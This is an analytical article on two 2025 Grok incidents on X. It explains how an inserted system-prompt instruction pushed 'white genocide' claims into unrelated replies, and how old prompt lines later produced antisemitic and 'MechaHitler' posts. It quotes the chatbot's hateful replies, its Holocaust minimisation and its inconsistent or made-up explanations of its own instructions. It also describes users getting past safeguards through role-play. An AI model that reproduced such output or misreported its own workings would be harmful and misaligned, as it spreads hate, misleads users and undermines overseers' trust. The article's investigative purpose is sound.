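# Grok's "white genocide" and "MechaHitler" incidents of 2025: causes, controls and implications

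## How Grok's replies on X are produced

In May 2025 Grok, a chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on the social network X, began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into replies on unrelated subjects. In July 2025 it posted antisemitic messages, praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". Both times xAI blamed changes to the instructions given to the model, not the model itself.

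Musk founded xAI in March 2023 and released Grok that November. X, formerly Twitter, became an xAI subsidiary in March 2025, so during both incidents one company owned the model, the account that posted its answers and the network on which people read them. xAI became part of SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, in February 2026. The company has changed its name twice since the incidents. Moon (2026) reported the first new name that July in *xAI is now officially known as SpaceXAI*, and Chu (2026) reported the second, SpaceXSI (SpaceX Super Intelligence), in October in *Elon Musk rebrands SpaceXAI following Trump directive*.

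In an April 2023 interview with the broadcaster Tucker Carlson, Musk complained that ChatGPT's makers were training it to be "politically correct", and he promised "a maximum truth-seeking AI" instead. He also calls this fault "woke", a word he has applied to Wikipedia too. Engineers can give a chatbot such an aim through training or through written instructions that the model receives before every answer. xAI used at least the second method. Its instructions for Grok's public account on X included the line "You are extremely skeptical", as The Verge's *xAI posts Grok's behind-the-scenes prompts* (2025) reported.

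### The path of one reply

The public account @grok is a bot that replies automatically when a user tags it. For example, someone who doubts a post about a minister's arrest can reply to it with "@grok is this true?" The account arrived on X on 7 March 2025, according to *Asking Grok* (Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs, 2026).

The user chooses the wording and the thread, which affects one reply, but whether Grok replies at all depends on the company. *Grok in the Wild* (Mei, Wolfe and colleagues, 2026) found that Grok answered about 62% of the posts that mentioned it between August and November 2025. *Fact-check?* (Wack and Warren, 2026) notes that by October 2026 only paying subscribers got answers at busy times.

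Software then gathers the user's message, earlier posts in the thread, and results from searches of the web and of X. These and xAI's own instructions make up the context, which is everything the model reads before it answers. Anyone who posts in the thread can influence the answers given there within seconds, without asking xAI, and people whose published material is retrieved by the search can influence every answer that draws on it, in any thread. xAI's engineers decide how much of the thread to include and how to search, so a change to their code can alter every reply as soon as it goes live.

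Web searches can feed Grok's earlier output back to it as evidence about what it is. Simon Willison, a programmer who blogs about language models, reproduced xAI's account of one such fault in Grok 4, the model xAI released in July 2025. Grok 4 had no surname, so when users asked for one, it searched the internet and found a viral meme about its having called itself "MechaHitler". To address this, xAI edited the model's instructions.

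Those instructions are the system prompt, text that the company places before every conversation and that the user normally does not see. The operator sets it, meaning the company, or anyone inside it, with the power to set the instructions and software around a deployed model. *Grok 系统提示词最新完整版* (2025), a guide on the Chinese developer site Volcengine, reprints in translation xAI's prompt file for its private chat assistant. The file is a template that software fills in. Lines about searching are left out if search is off, and lines about remembering past conversations appear only if memory is on. The text that reaches the model therefore depends on both what someone wrote and the software's settings.

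An edit to the system prompt can take effect with the next reply and may not require many people. Igor Babuschkin of xAI, in a post that Willison quotes, described an employee "pushing a change to the prompt" without asking anyone at the company for confirmation. Mei and colleagues recorded a mean of about 13,000 replies an hour in the autumn of 2025, or some 310,000 a day. They took that count after both incidents, so it gives only the order of magnitude of how many replies an edit could have affected in May and July.

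Now the model writes. It works in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Call the system prompt *s*, the thread *t*, the search results *r*, the user's message *u* and the weights *w*, the weights being the numbers learned in training that make up the model itself. At each step the model computes a probability for every possible next token,

P(next token | *s*, *t*, *r*, *u*, the reply so far; *w*),

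and the software picks one, adds it to the reply and repeats. The user supplies *u*, other users supply *t*, and most of *r* comes from the wider internet. These differ from one reply to the next. Only *s* and *w*, along with the software that assembles everything, stay much the same across all of them. If the same strange claim turns up on one afternoon under posts that have nothing to do with each other, the likely place to look is in those shared parts. A bad thread or a bad search result would show up more locally.

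Changing *w* takes another round of training, which only people with access to the training systems can do. The new weights then affect every reply from every product that uses them.

Many operators pass a finished answer through a filter, a separate program that blocks or replaces text it classes as unacceptable. The operator can tighten or loosen a filter about as fast as it can edit a prompt, and the change affects every reply at once. It isn't clear what filter, if any, the reply bot had in 2025, because xAI's published prompts do not cover this step and outsiders can't tell a blocked answer from a tag that the bot ignored. Some abusive text got past whatever safeguards there were. *@GrokSet* (Migliarini, Ercevik and colleagues, 2026) collected about 1.1 million posts from conversations with the bot between March and October 2025. It found that users got around the bot's safeguards without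 any technical trick, by asking it to play a character or by writing in a tone that it then copied.

Last, the answer appears in the thread under the @grok name. In the spring of 2025 the median wait was 2.68 minutes, by Bobek and colleagues' measurement; Wack and Warren put the typical wait in early 2026 at a matter of seconds. Few people see any one reply. In Mei and colleagues' sample half had 20 views or fewer after two days. But the mean was 147, and at 13,000 replies an hour that makes nearly two million views for each hour's output. (The view counts come from English-language replies only, so this is rough.)

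Grok's replies on X are public as soon as they are posted, whereas other people see a private chatbot's bad answer only if someone publishes it. *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* (Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou, 2026) makes the same point about sexualised images of real people, arguing that requesting, generating and distributing them on X have become one public act. The company can delete a reply, but by then people have read it, and later searches can find it until it is deleted.

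### Editing the prompt or retraining the model

Both of xAI's explanations turn on the difference between *s* and *w*, so it helps to see what a change to each involves.

Fine-tuning is further training that changes a model's weights to change its behavior. Engineers collect many example conversations with the answers they want, run the model on them, and adjust the weights slightly to make those answers more probable. They then have to test the model, because the same weights produce its answers on every subject, and an adjustment meant for one topic can affect another. Finally, they load the new weights onto the machines that serve users. A small job might need only hours of computing, but preparing the examples and testing the model also take staff time. Grok-1, the company's first model, had 314 billion weights, and Mei and colleagues give an estimate of 1.7 trillion for Grok 4.

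Editing the system prompt means changing a text file. The model needs no further training, because it learned to follow written instructions during its original training. Adding a few words to the prompt requires only a tiny amount of extra computing for each reply. In April 2025 xAI charged outside developers $3 per million tokens (about 750,000 words) of input to Grok 3. At that price, an extra instruction of 100 words costs four hundredths of a cent per reply, or about five dollars an hour at a rate of 13,000 replies an hour.

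The edit is just as easy to undo by restoring the old prompt text. It doesn't change the model's weights, so the next reply uses the same model and prompt as before the edit. However, what Grok has already posted can re-enter its input through threads and searches, as the surname episode showed.

The drawback of editing the prompt is that nobody can tell from an instruction's wording what it will do. Its effect depends on the rest of the prompt and on the thread, so an engineer who tries it on twenty questions has tested very few of the contexts it will appear in across 310,000 threads a day. The effects of fine-tuning are also hard to predict, but fine-tuning takes more work, which leaves more points at which somebody might check the change. With a prompt edit, the company has to add those checks on purpose.

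### The reply bot and the private app

People also use Grok privately through its own website and phone apps. On X, tagging @grok produces a public reply, while a button on a post opens a private chat about that post, as Mei and colleagues explain. Because the name is the same everywhere, a user could reasonably expect the same answers.

The Grok app and the reply bot have separate prompts, however, which xAI publishes on the code-sharing site GitHub as "Prompts for our Grok chat assistant and the `@grok` bot on X". An employee who edits only one prompt changes only that product's behaviour, even if both products use identical weights. The app also receives one person's conversation, perhaps with uploaded files and memories of earlier chats, while the bot receives a public thread in which strangers may be joking, baiting each other or quoting something vile to condemn it.

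The model weights can also differ during a rollout. Before announcing Grok 4.1 in November 2025, xAI spent two weeks quietly using the new model for part of its live traffic. During such a rollout, two people can ask Grok the same question on the same day and get answers from different models. Even when the model and all its inputs are the same, the wording will usually vary because the software picks tokens partly at random.

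There is some evidence that the setup affects quality. *@Grok Is This True?* (Renault, Mosleh and Rand, 2026) compared the reply bot's verdicts on 100 posts with those of human fact-checkers and found that they agreed 54.5% of the time. Versions of Grok accessed through xAI's programming interface, outside X, agreed with the fact-checkers more often. The comparison doesn't show which difference mattered, because a version offered to programmers may differ from the bot in its weights as well as its instructions. It is still a reason to treat a normal answer from the private app on the day of an incident as weak evidence about the public account, though such an answer does suggest that the trouble lies in something the two products do not share.

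### What people ask it

People who message Grok on X mostly ask for information, and very often ask whether something is true. Indicator's *Grok is this true* reported, using data from Renault and colleagues, that "@grok is this true?" was the most common message to the bot in its first six months on X.

Estimates of the share of requests that involve fact-checking vary between studies. Bobek and colleagues sampled 169,137 requests from March to May 2025, a period that includes the May incident, and used a language model to assign each request a single purpose. Verification accounted for 17.8%, behind general requests for information at 36.6%. Mei and colleagues studied 41,735 English-language interactions from later in the year, allowed each to fall into several categories, and classified 21.7% as fact-checking. Renault and colleagues found a share of only 7.6%, but their count covered English-language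 requests to two bots, Grok and one from the search company Perplexity. That share amounts to about 1.67 million requests in under eight months.

The other large use of Grok is in arguments. Nearly 80% of the requests in Bobek and colleagues' sample were replies inside existing threads, typically posted hours after the thread began. In 18.9% of the exchanges that Mei and colleagues studied, the user wanted support for a position, and in 13.5% the user was debating Grok. One user kept asking for lists of ten anti-vaccine campaigners who had died of COVID-19 and used the lists in a public argument. Migliarini and colleagues found people using Grok as a referee in disputes over Nigerian politics, the war in Ukraine and vaccine safety. Grok named Peter Obi when asked to choose among three Nigerian presidential candidates on competence and credibility.

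Correcting someone through Grok may also be a way to avoid hostility. *Using Grok to Avoid Personal Attacks While Correcting Misinformation on X* (Caramancion, 2026) found that corrections made through Grok did not draw personal attacks, while corrections that people made directly often did. This is an association, and the study does not claim that Grok prevents hostility.

It is harder to say whether users should rely on Grok to settle disputes. In a later comparison by Renault and colleagues, which Wack and Warren cite, Grok 3's verdicts on 188 posts matched a professional fact-checker's 57.9% of the time. The professionals matched each other only 59.3% of the time, so Grok did about as well as this comparison allows. However, its answers give readers little to check. Of the answers from January and February 2026 that Wack and Warren examined, 30.4% named a source or gave a link. Most of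 the rest referred to unnamed reports or searches, and about a tenth gave only a verdict.

Readers still believe these replies to a measurable degree. In an experiment with 1,592 people in the United States, Renault and colleagues found that seeing a chatbot's fact-check shifted beliefs about as much as professional fact-checks have in other studies. An operator who rewrites the reply bot's instructions is therefore changing something that people use to decide what is true, often in the middle of an argument. Mei and colleagues saw users ask the bot in the autumn of 2025, months after the May incident, whether there was a "white genocide" in South Africa.

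## May 2025: an inserted instruction about "white genocide"

The May incident involved a far-right conspiracy theory that somebody is organising the killing of white South Africans, especially farmers, to wipe them out. Attacks on farms do happen, but *Elon Musk’s AI says it was ‘instructed by my creators at xAI’* (Nolan and Smith, 2025) cites South African police data in which the victims come from every racial group and the motive is usually theft. It also cites a 2018 analysis by the Southern Poverty Law Center, an American civil rights group, which found that white people, about 9% of the population, were underrepresented among murder victims. A South African court ruled in 2025 that the supposed genocide was "clearly imagined" and "not real", according to *Elon Musk’s Grok AI chatbot loses it* (PinkNews, 2025).

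The claim was already in the news that week. On Monday 12 May the United States admitted a first group of Afrikaners, white South Africans of mainly Dutch descent, as refugees, and President Trump spoke of a genocide against them. Musk, who grew up in South Africa and was then a close adviser to Trump, had promoted the same idea for months, according to *Musk's Grok AI chatbot says it ‘appears that I was instructed'* (2025), a CNBC report published by NBC DFW.

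The day before the incident, Grok publicly contradicted Musk about the murders of white farmers. That Tuesday, Musk shared a video of a road lined with white crosses and wrote, "So many crosses." The original poster had said there was one cross for each murdered white farmer. When users asked Grok if this was true, it answered that the crosses were the Witkruis Monument and stood for murdered farmers of any race, according to Gizmodo's *Elon Musk’s xAI Says ‘Unauthorized Modification’ Made Grok Spout White Genocide Conspiracy*. Grok probably had the wrong monument. Journalists later found that the crosses in a video that Musk had shared came from a roadside protest in 2020, but the farmer who put those up confirmed that they honoured farmers of all races.

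### Wednesday 14 May

According to xAI, someone changed the reply bot's prompt at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on Wednesday. (The company wrote "PST", which literally means 4:15 a.m. in California in May, but Gizmodo read it as 3:15.) The time of the first odd replies is less clear. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* dates them to the early hours, while CNBC reports that users noticed them on Wednesday afternoon. The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) says that Aric Toler, an investigative reporter at The New York Times, was the first to document them.

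404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* reported that when a baseball podcast's account asked for the statistics of Gunnar Henderson of the Baltimore Orioles, Grok gave a figure and then discussed farm murders and the song "Kill the Boer". ("Boer" means a farmer or an Afrikaner. The song comes from the struggle against apartheid, and a South African court held in 2022 that it was not hate speech.) Another user asked about the pitcher Max Scherzer's earnings and got an answer that didn't mention baseball. Grok also brought up South Africa in response to a question about how often HBO had changed its name, a request to explain a message from Pope Leo XIV in terms of the video game Fortnite, and a picture of a small dog. TechCentral reported that Grok replied to a post about enterprise software by comparing switching to swapping a favourite Lego castle for wooden blocks,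 and a few sentences later was discussing the evidence on South Africa. One user got an answer on the subject in the voice of Jar Jar Binks, the Star Wars character.

When users complained that they had asked about a cartoon or a landscape, Grok apologised and then brought up South Africa again. A complaint changes only the user's part of the context, so the cause probably lay in a part shared by every reply.

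Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* reported that the replies stopped after some hours and that many had been deleted. The Daily Beast found most of them gone by Wednesday afternoon. xAI gave no count. In Bobek and colleagues' sample from that spring, a reply rarely reached anyone besides the user who had asked for it, so most people who saw the "white genocide" replies probably saw them through screenshots and the news.

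By Thursday morning the bot was behaving normally. When Nolan and Smith asked it about the claim that day, it called the claim "widely debunked" and said that no credible evidence supported it. xAI did not answer reporters' questions until late that evening, when it posted a statement on X. Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025) is time-stamped 4:50 AM UTC on Friday, or 9:50 on Thursday night in California, so the explanation came within about 43 hours of the edit. xAI wrote that an "unauthorized modification" had "directed Grok to provide a specific response on a political topic". It said that the change had bypassed its review process and had since been reversed. The company promised closer checks and said it would publish its prompts.

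### Why every subject led to South Africa

The fullest version of the instruction comes from Zeynep Tufekci, a Princeton professor and New York Times columnist, who got Grok to produce what it called the verbatim text. The Independent's *Elon Musk’s AI chatbot blames ‘programming error’ for Holocaust denial* (2025) prints most of it. It opens "When responding to queries" and tells the model to "accept the narrative of 'white genocide' in South Africa as real". The model is to acknowledge that the issue is complex but include this narrative in its answers "even if the query is unrelated". It is also to remain "skeptical of mainstream narratives that dismiss these claims" and not to condone violence. Landymore's *Grok AI Claims Elon Musk Told It to Go on Lunatic Rants* quotes a further clause, which tells the model to treat farm attacks and "Kill the Boer" as racially motivated.

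If this is roughly right, the instruction applied to every message, because its condition was "when responding to queries". A system prompt instruction meant for one subject needs a narrower condition, such as "when users ask about South Africa". A question about a shortstop doesn't meet that condition, so if the model follows the instruction, the extra text should barely change the probabilities of its next words. With the broader condition, the model has to both answer the question and say something about South Africa, and many of the replies do so in that order with no transition.

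Tufekci thought someone at xAI had meant the instruction to cover only questions about racial violence in South Africa, but got the first four words wrong and so applied it to everything. Such a mistake is plausible, and it would explain why the result was so conspicuous. But the same text also contains the phrase "even if the query is unrelated", which is an instruction to do exactly what Grok did. Either whoever wrote it wanted the topic raised everywhere, or the phrase was not in the real instruction and Grok made it up to explain behaviour that people were already complaining about.

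The inserted instruction produced much less agreement than it demanded. The reply about Henderson ended with "no conclusive evidence of genocide per mainstream analyses". The HBO reply said that courts and experts blamed general crime, but added, "I remain skeptical of both narratives". The one about the Pope said that courts dismissed the genocide as a myth, but called the truth "murky". Other replies leaned toward accepting the genocide claim. The Daily Beast quotes one that said "distrust in mainstream denials of targeted violence is warranted" and recommended listening to "voices like Musk". People chose which replies to screenshot, so these examples don't show how common each kind was. They do show that the edit made Grok raise the subject far more reliably than it made Grok take a side.

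This is probably because the instruction was only one influence among several. The model had learned from a great deal of text that rejects the claim, the bot's standing prompt included an instruction to be extremely skeptical, and its searches returned court rulings and news reports. Mark Riedl, who directs Georgia Tech's School of Interactive Computing, told 404 Media that models can react unpredictably to hidden instructions, especially when these conflict with other instructions. A compromise such as "this is highly debated" is one such reaction, but it still misleads because it treats a claim that a court had called imaginary as an open question.

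### How far to trust the wording

A language model can copy out the instructions in its context when asked, but it can also make up plausible instructions that nobody wrote. A reader can't tell the two apart by looking. Tufekci warned that the text she got from Grok might be made up.

Grok also had enough public material to invent an explanation. When CNBC asked it, "Did someone program Grok to discuss 'white genocide' specifically?", it replied that this appeared to be so, citing X users' posts and news reports about its own behaviour. It named Musk's influence as the likely source "given his public statements on the matter". This was an inference from the news that any reader of X could have made that afternoon.

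CNBC got such answers through several accounts, but how much this strengthens the evidence for a real instruction depends on how independent the answers were. Suppose a bot that has the instruction would give a certain description of it with probability *p*, and a bot that is making things up would give the same description with probability *q*. If the conversations were independent, each would multiply the odds in favour of a real instruction by *p*/*q*, and ten would multiply them by (*p*/*q*)¹⁰, which is about a thousand even if *p* is only twice *q*. These conversations were not independent, because they all came from one model, which will tend to invent similar things when people ask it similar leading questions, and its searches could find the same viral posts each time. In the worst case, the later answers add no evidence beyond the first. The repetition does rule out a forged screenshot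 or a quirk of one user's thread.

Replies to users who hadn't asked about instructions are better evidence. When a user in a thread about a congressional hearing asked whether Robert F. Kennedy Jr. spreads misinformation, Grok wrote an equivocal paragraph about Kennedy and then added, "I'm instructed to accept white genocide as real" (Thompson, *Elon Musk's Grok Chatbot Faces Backlash Over White Genocide Claims*, 2025). Another user asked, in cruder words, whether we were all doomed. Grok's answer brought up "white genocide", which it said it was "instructed to accept as real based on the provided facts" (IBTimes UK, *Elon Musk's Grok AI Stuns Users With Racially Charged Replies*, 2025). Neither question invited a claim about instructions, the threads were unrelated, and the wording is nearly the same. One reply may have picked up the phrase from posts about another, but a shared instruction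 is the simpler explanation.

Grok's later accounts are much weaker evidence. Once xAI had restored the old prompt, the deleted instruction was no longer in the context and the model's weights contained no record of it, so anything Grok wrote about it came from searches or users, or was made up. Its accounts differed. It told Nolan and Smith that its creators had "explicitly directed" it to accept the claim and that the problem had since been fixed. It told CNBC on Thursday morning that nobody had programmed it to promote any such claim. A reader of The Present Age (2025) posted a third account, in which Grok said there had been no directive, only an "over-weighted subset of training data".

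xAI's statement contradicts the last two, and it came from people who could read the actual file. It confirms that an instruction existed, that it was in the reply bot's prompt and that it called for a particular answer on a political subject. It doesn't confirm a word of Tufekci's text. So the gist is about as well established as it could be without the file itself, and the exact wording is not.

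### Other explanations

Before xAI's statement, outsiders had to infer the cause from Grok's replies. Paul Graham, co-founder of the start-up investor Y Combinator, thought they looked like "the sort of buggy behavior you get from a recently applied patch". 404 Media asked Riedl and Matthew Guzdial, an AI researcher at the University of Alberta, and both pointed to the system prompt. Guzdial reasoned that changing the model's weights, a subtler method, would have taken much longer and affected only the answers to relevant questions. A block of text inserted before every message would produce replies like these, in which the bot seems to ignore what the user asked.

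Training could in principle have caused the replies too. Someone might have fine-tuned the model on answers about South Africa, or slipped slanted material into its training data, which researchers call poisoning. Riedl allowed that badly done fine-tuning might explain the replies if the model had overfitted, meaning that it applied the new pattern where it did not belong. The off-topic replies therefore don't rule out training, but two other features are evidence against it. A model trained on examples that assert the genocide should mostly assert it, whereas Grok kept citing the courts against it. Training also leaves no sentence in the context for the model to quote, so "I'm instructed to accept" would be an odd thing for it to say. The quick recovery is weaker evidence against training than it looks, because an operator that has kept the old weights can load them again.

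Riedl also mentioned direct steering of the model's internals. In 2024 the AI company Anthropic found the pattern of activity inside its model Claude that corresponded to the Golden Gate Bridge, and amplified it. When asked how to spend $10, this "Golden Gate Claude" recommended driving across the bridge and paying the toll. When asked for a love story, it wrote about a car that longed to cross the bridge. The bridge became part of the answer itself, whereas most of the Grok replies that reporters quoted contained a normal answer and a separate passage about South Africa. Steering also takes far more preparation than editing a text file, and Riedl said nobody does it by accident.

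Landymore describes an alternative explanation from Colin Fraser, a data scientist at Meta. Grok had referred to a "Post Analysis" in several replies. Fraser guessed that a second model, hidden from users, searched the web and X, wrote an analysis of the post, and added it to Grok's context. If someone had given the instruction to that second model, Grok's own system prompt would not mention South Africa, and a user who asked Grok for the instruction would get a reconstruction. Grok would receive the claim as background information, which fits the odd phrase "based on the provided facts".

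xAI's reference to "the Grok response bot's prompt on X" fits the simple story better, but it doesn't exclude Fraser's, since a second model would need a prompt as well. In both versions somebody edited text and left the weights alone. The practical difference is that in Fraser's version, publishing the main system prompt would not have revealed the change.

The bot's behaviour supports xAI's account of the mechanism. But xAI could also change Grok's answers by means other than the prompt, as The Decoder pointed out. In February, users found that the prompt told Grok to ignore sources naming Musk and Trump as spreaders of misinformation, and xAI withdrew the instruction. In tests in April, Grok nonetheless no longer made its earlier criticisms of the two men, although by xAI's account the prompt had not changed. This doesn't show that anyone used a second method on 14 May, but it is a reason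 not to assume that xAI controls Grok's answers only through the prompt.

### What xAI did not disclose

xAI never published the text of the edit. It did not name the person who made it or give a motive, and, as Engadget noted, it did not say what happened to anyone involved. After the February incident, it had at least described the person responsible as a former OpenAI employee who had not yet absorbed the company's culture.

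Many people suspected that Musk was behind the edit, because he had been posting about South Africa all week and Grok had contradicted him the day before. Gizmodo argued this at length but conceded that there was no proof, and that employees might have made the change on their own to please him after seeing Grok correct him. The hour of the edit prompted jokes about how late Musk stays up, but he was in the Middle East, where it was early afternoon, so the timing doesn't help either way. The evidence suggests that he might have welcomed such an edit, but doesn't show that he ordered it or knew about it.

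The phrase "a rogue employee's action", which appears in some of the coverage, comes from one of Grok's replies. xAI's statement only implies that an insider was responsible, by promising to stop "xAI employees" from changing the prompt without review. In July, *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025) still said only that "someone" had made the modification, and no later report or court filing is publicly known to have identified the person. Outsiders can compare xAI's claim of a "modification" with what the bot did, but they can't check whether the change was "unauthorized" without knowing who made it and at whose request.

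### The Holocaust replies

On Thursday 15 May, the day after the edit, a user asked Grok how many Jews the Nazis had killed. Mediaite's *Elon Musk’s AI Bot Grok Claims ‘Unauthorized Change’ Led to Holocaust Denial* (2025) reported that Grok attributed the figure of about six million to "mainstream sources" and said it was skeptical without primary evidence because "numbers can be manipulated for political narratives". In the same reply, Grok condemned the genocide and called the scale of the tragedy undeniable. There is abundant primary evidence, including the Nazis' own records, and the US State Department counts gross minimisation of the number of victims as Holocaust denial.

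On Friday another user asked Grok why it had been skeptical. The reply attributed this to the unauthorized change of 14 May. According to the reply, the change had made Grok "question mainstream narratives", and xAI had corrected it by the 15th. Futurism (2025) quotes two replies with different explanations, one calling the Holocaust answer "nuanced, not skeptical" and the other attributing it to a "programming error". By Sunday, when The Independent checked, Grok's answers gave the six million figure and cited "extensive historical evidence" for it.

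*Task Force Letter to xAI re Grok Antisemitism* (2025), a July letter to Musk published by the Office of Senator Hickenlooper, says that xAI issued a statement blaming Grok's Holocaust comment on an "unauthorized modification". However, xAI's statement of 15 May was about the South African replies, and The Decoder wrote four days later that xAI had not clarified whether the two were connected. It was Grok that explicitly linked the Holocaust comment to the edit, at a point when it could read about the edit but no longer had it in its context.

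The edit could still have led to the Holocaust reply. Tufekci's text includes an instruction to be skeptical of "mainstream narratives", and The Decoder suggested that Grok had applied this to the Holocaust too, probably without anyone intending it. But the skepticism in the text applies only to narratives that dismiss the South African claims, so Grok would have to have extended the instruction well beyond its stated subject. The exact wording matters here, and nobody outside xAI has it. The timing also makes the link uncertain. CNBC found Grok answering normally about South Africa on Thursday morning, and the Holocaust reply dates from the same day. If the reply came later in the day, the edit was probably already gone.

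Another possible cause is the bot's ordinary prompt, which told it to be extremely skeptical. That instruction could produce doubts about a death toll at any time, depending on the question and on chance variation in wording. If this was the cause, restoring the old prompt would not have removed it.

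## July 2025: the antisemitic and "MechaHitler" replies

The second incident came less than eight weeks after the first, and in between, Musk promised to change Grok's politics. In June Grok told a user that right-wing political violence had been more frequent and deadlier than left-wing violence since 2016. NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) points out that this was correct, but Musk accused Grok of "parroting legacy media". On 21 June he asked X users for "politically incorrect, but nonetheless factually true" statements to train Grok on. The suggestions Czopek looked at included claims that second-hand smoke isn't real and that Michelle Obama is a man. Outsiders don't know whether xAI used any of them.

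### From the announcement to the apology

On Friday 4 July Musk wrote that xAI had "improved @Grok significantly" and that users should notice "a difference when you ask Grok questions".

Users noticed some differences in Grok's replies that weekend. When one asked whether electing more Democrats would be bad, Grok answered that it would be "detrimental" and cited the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank. When the same user asked about Republicans, Grok said that electing more of them wasn't "inherently bad". *No, Grok, No*, by the blogger thezvi, reproduces a thread about films in which Grok wrote that Jewish executives dominated the big studios and that critics connected this with themes "some view as subversive". But Grok had not become uniformly right-wing. On Saturday it blamed Trump's and Musk's cuts to the weather service for some of the deaths in floods that had just hit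 Texas.

xAI then changed the prompt that it publishes for Grok. New lines told Grok to "assume subjective viewpoints sourced from the media are biased" and to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect", provided that it could substantiate them. Another told it never to mention these instructions unless a user asked directly. One user who compared the versions said that xAI had also removed lines about being cautious with posts on X and with search results.

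Sources disagree about the day of this change. *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) cites Lucas Hansen, a co-founder of the AI nonprofit CivAI, who put it on Monday 7 July. JNS's *Musk's xAI apologizes after Grok posts antisemitic, violent content* gives 6 July. xAI published the change on Sunday 6 July at 7:01 p.m. Eastern, according to The Verge's *xAI updated Grok to be more 'politically incorrect'*. The Verge's article came out on Monday, which may explain the later date. xAI updated the public copy by hand, so the live bot could have received the lines earlier or later.

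The new prompt lines can explain the weekend's answers only if xAI was already using them before it published them. According to The Verge, the thread about films came before the new lines appeared, and when the answer about Democrats was circulating, one user remarked that the published prompt hadn't changed.

xAI later blamed a separate software update that went live at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on Monday 7 July. By the company's account, staff saw bad replies on Tuesday morning and started to investigate. They disabled the bot at about 3:13 p.m., at least three hours after first noticing the problem. During the day Grok praised Hitler, repeated stereotypes about Jews, wrote violent fantasies about a real person and called itself "MechaHitler", the name of a robotic Hitler in the video game *Wolfenstein*.

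The shutdown came at 3:13 p.m. in California, which is 6:13 p.m. in New York, so some reports put it in the afternoon and others in the evening. xAI's description of the shutdown is a little too simple. NPR noticed that Grok stopped giving text answers first and kept replying with images until later.

Shortly before the shutdown, at around 6 p.m. Eastern, Grok condemned Hitler and called its earlier posts "an unacceptable error from an earlier model iteration". There is no sign that an earlier model wrote them. In the same reply, Grok identified itself as Grok 3, the model in use all day, and it has no reliable knowledge of its own versions. About an hour later, xAI wrote on the @grok account that it was removing the posts and had acted to "ban hate speech before Grok posts on X". This suggests that xAI had added or tightened a filter on finished replies. Any such filter already in place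 had let these replies through.

That evening's statement also promised to "update the model where training could be improved", but four days later xAI said that the model was not the cause.

On Wednesday 9 July, Musk wrote that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts" and "too eager to please and be manipulated". xAI released Grok 4 that night, as it had planned before the incident. Its full explanation, which opened with an apology for "the horrific behavior that many experienced", came overnight between Friday 11 and Saturday 12 July. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* dates it to late Friday, and Gold's *xAI issues lengthy apology for violent and antisemitic Grok social media posts* dates it to early Saturday.

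### The old instructions

xAI traced the replies to "an update to a code path upstream of the @grok bot", meaning the software that prepares the model's input before the model runs. That software still contained deprecated code, which is code that programmers have marked as out of use but have not deleted. The update brought some of it back into operation, and for 16 hours it added eleven old instructions to what the model read. xAI wrote that the fault was "independent of the underlying language model" and that no other service using Grok was affected. This fits what users saw. thezvi noted that, by all reports, only the public bot had gone wrong, while the private Grok answered as usual.

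In the notation introduced earlier, *s* grew longer and *w* did not change, as in May. But by xAI's account, nobody in July wrote a new instruction or meant to change the prompt. The extra text came from another part of the software, so an engineer who opened the current prompt file that Tuesday morning would probably have found nothing wrong with it.

Several of the old instructions look harmless. Grok had to answer in the language of the post, give no links, admit when it was guessing and promise users no actions. Other instructions set its attitude, describing Grok as "maximally based" ("based" is internet slang for saying what you think no matter who objects) and "extremely skeptical", a description also used in the prompt published in May. Grok also had to mention any news or backstory related to a post.

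To find out which instructions did the damage, xAI ran what engineers call ablations. An ablation removes one part of a system and repeats the test. Here that would mean giving the bot a thread that had gone wrong, leaving out an instruction, and checking whether the reply was still hateful. xAI named three lines as the culprits:

- Grok was to "tell it like it is" without worrying about offending "people who are politically correct".
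- It was to take in the "tone, context and language of the post" and match them in its answer.
- It was to write "just like a human" and be engaging, without repeating what the post already contained.

According to xAI, these lines led Grok to set aside its "core values" in some cases in order to be engaging, and to reinforce any leanings users had already shown in a thread, including hate speech. The company emphasized the line about tone, which it said made Grok prioritize matching earlier posts, even vile ones, over answering responsibly or refusing.

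xAI published no numbers with this. It did not say how often replies turned hateful with all eleven lines in place, or how far the rate fell when it took each one out. Instructions can also act in combination. Eleven lines allow 2¹¹ = 2,048 combinations, and "multiple ablations and experiments" may have covered only a small part of them.

The wording of at least one line that xAI did not name seems to appear in Grok's replies. In one reply Grok described MechaHitler as "engineered for maximum based output", which is close to that line's "maximally based". The Post Millennial's *Grok apologizes for update that spawned antisemitic, racist posts* quotes another, in which Grok joked that if Musk wiped its mind that night, "at least I'll die based". People on X often use the word "based", so Grok could have picked it up from a thread. The first phrase is still modest evidence that the old instructions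 were in the context, but it can't show that they were enough to cause the replies.

Before the apology, most people who looked for a cause blamed the prompt lines that xAI had published on Sunday. Willison did too, but he updated his post when xAI blamed different lines, which had not been in the published prompts. xAI's later actions are consistent with its account. It removed the line about "politically incorrect" claims on 8 July, but a week later it brought back a prompt that allowed such answers, according to The Decoder's summary of a New York Times analysis. That would have been reckless if xAI believed that this line had produced the praise of Hitler.

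### The "Cindy Steinberg" thread

The best-documented case began with an X account under the name Cindy Steinberg. After floods in Texas killed children at a Christian summer camp, the account's user posted that they were glad, because "White kids are just future fascists". It was almost certainly a troll account; thezvi points to its stolen and AI-generated photos and its thin posting history. The name was part of the provocation, since it encouraged readers to blame Jews for the post.

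According to Newser's *Musk's Chatbot Begins Calling Itself 'MechaHitler'*, which summarises a Rolling Stone report, users directed a large amount of antisemitic abuse at the account, and Grok apparently absorbed it. A user then showed Grok a screenshot of a woman and asked who she was. Grok named her as Steinberg, accused her of celebrating the deaths and added, "and that surname? Every damn time, as they say". "Every damn time" refers to an antisemitic meme that people post in response to Jewish names. Grok also misidentified the woman. NPR found a 2021 TikTok video that appears to be the source of the screenshot, and the account that Grok tagged seems to have had no connection with her.

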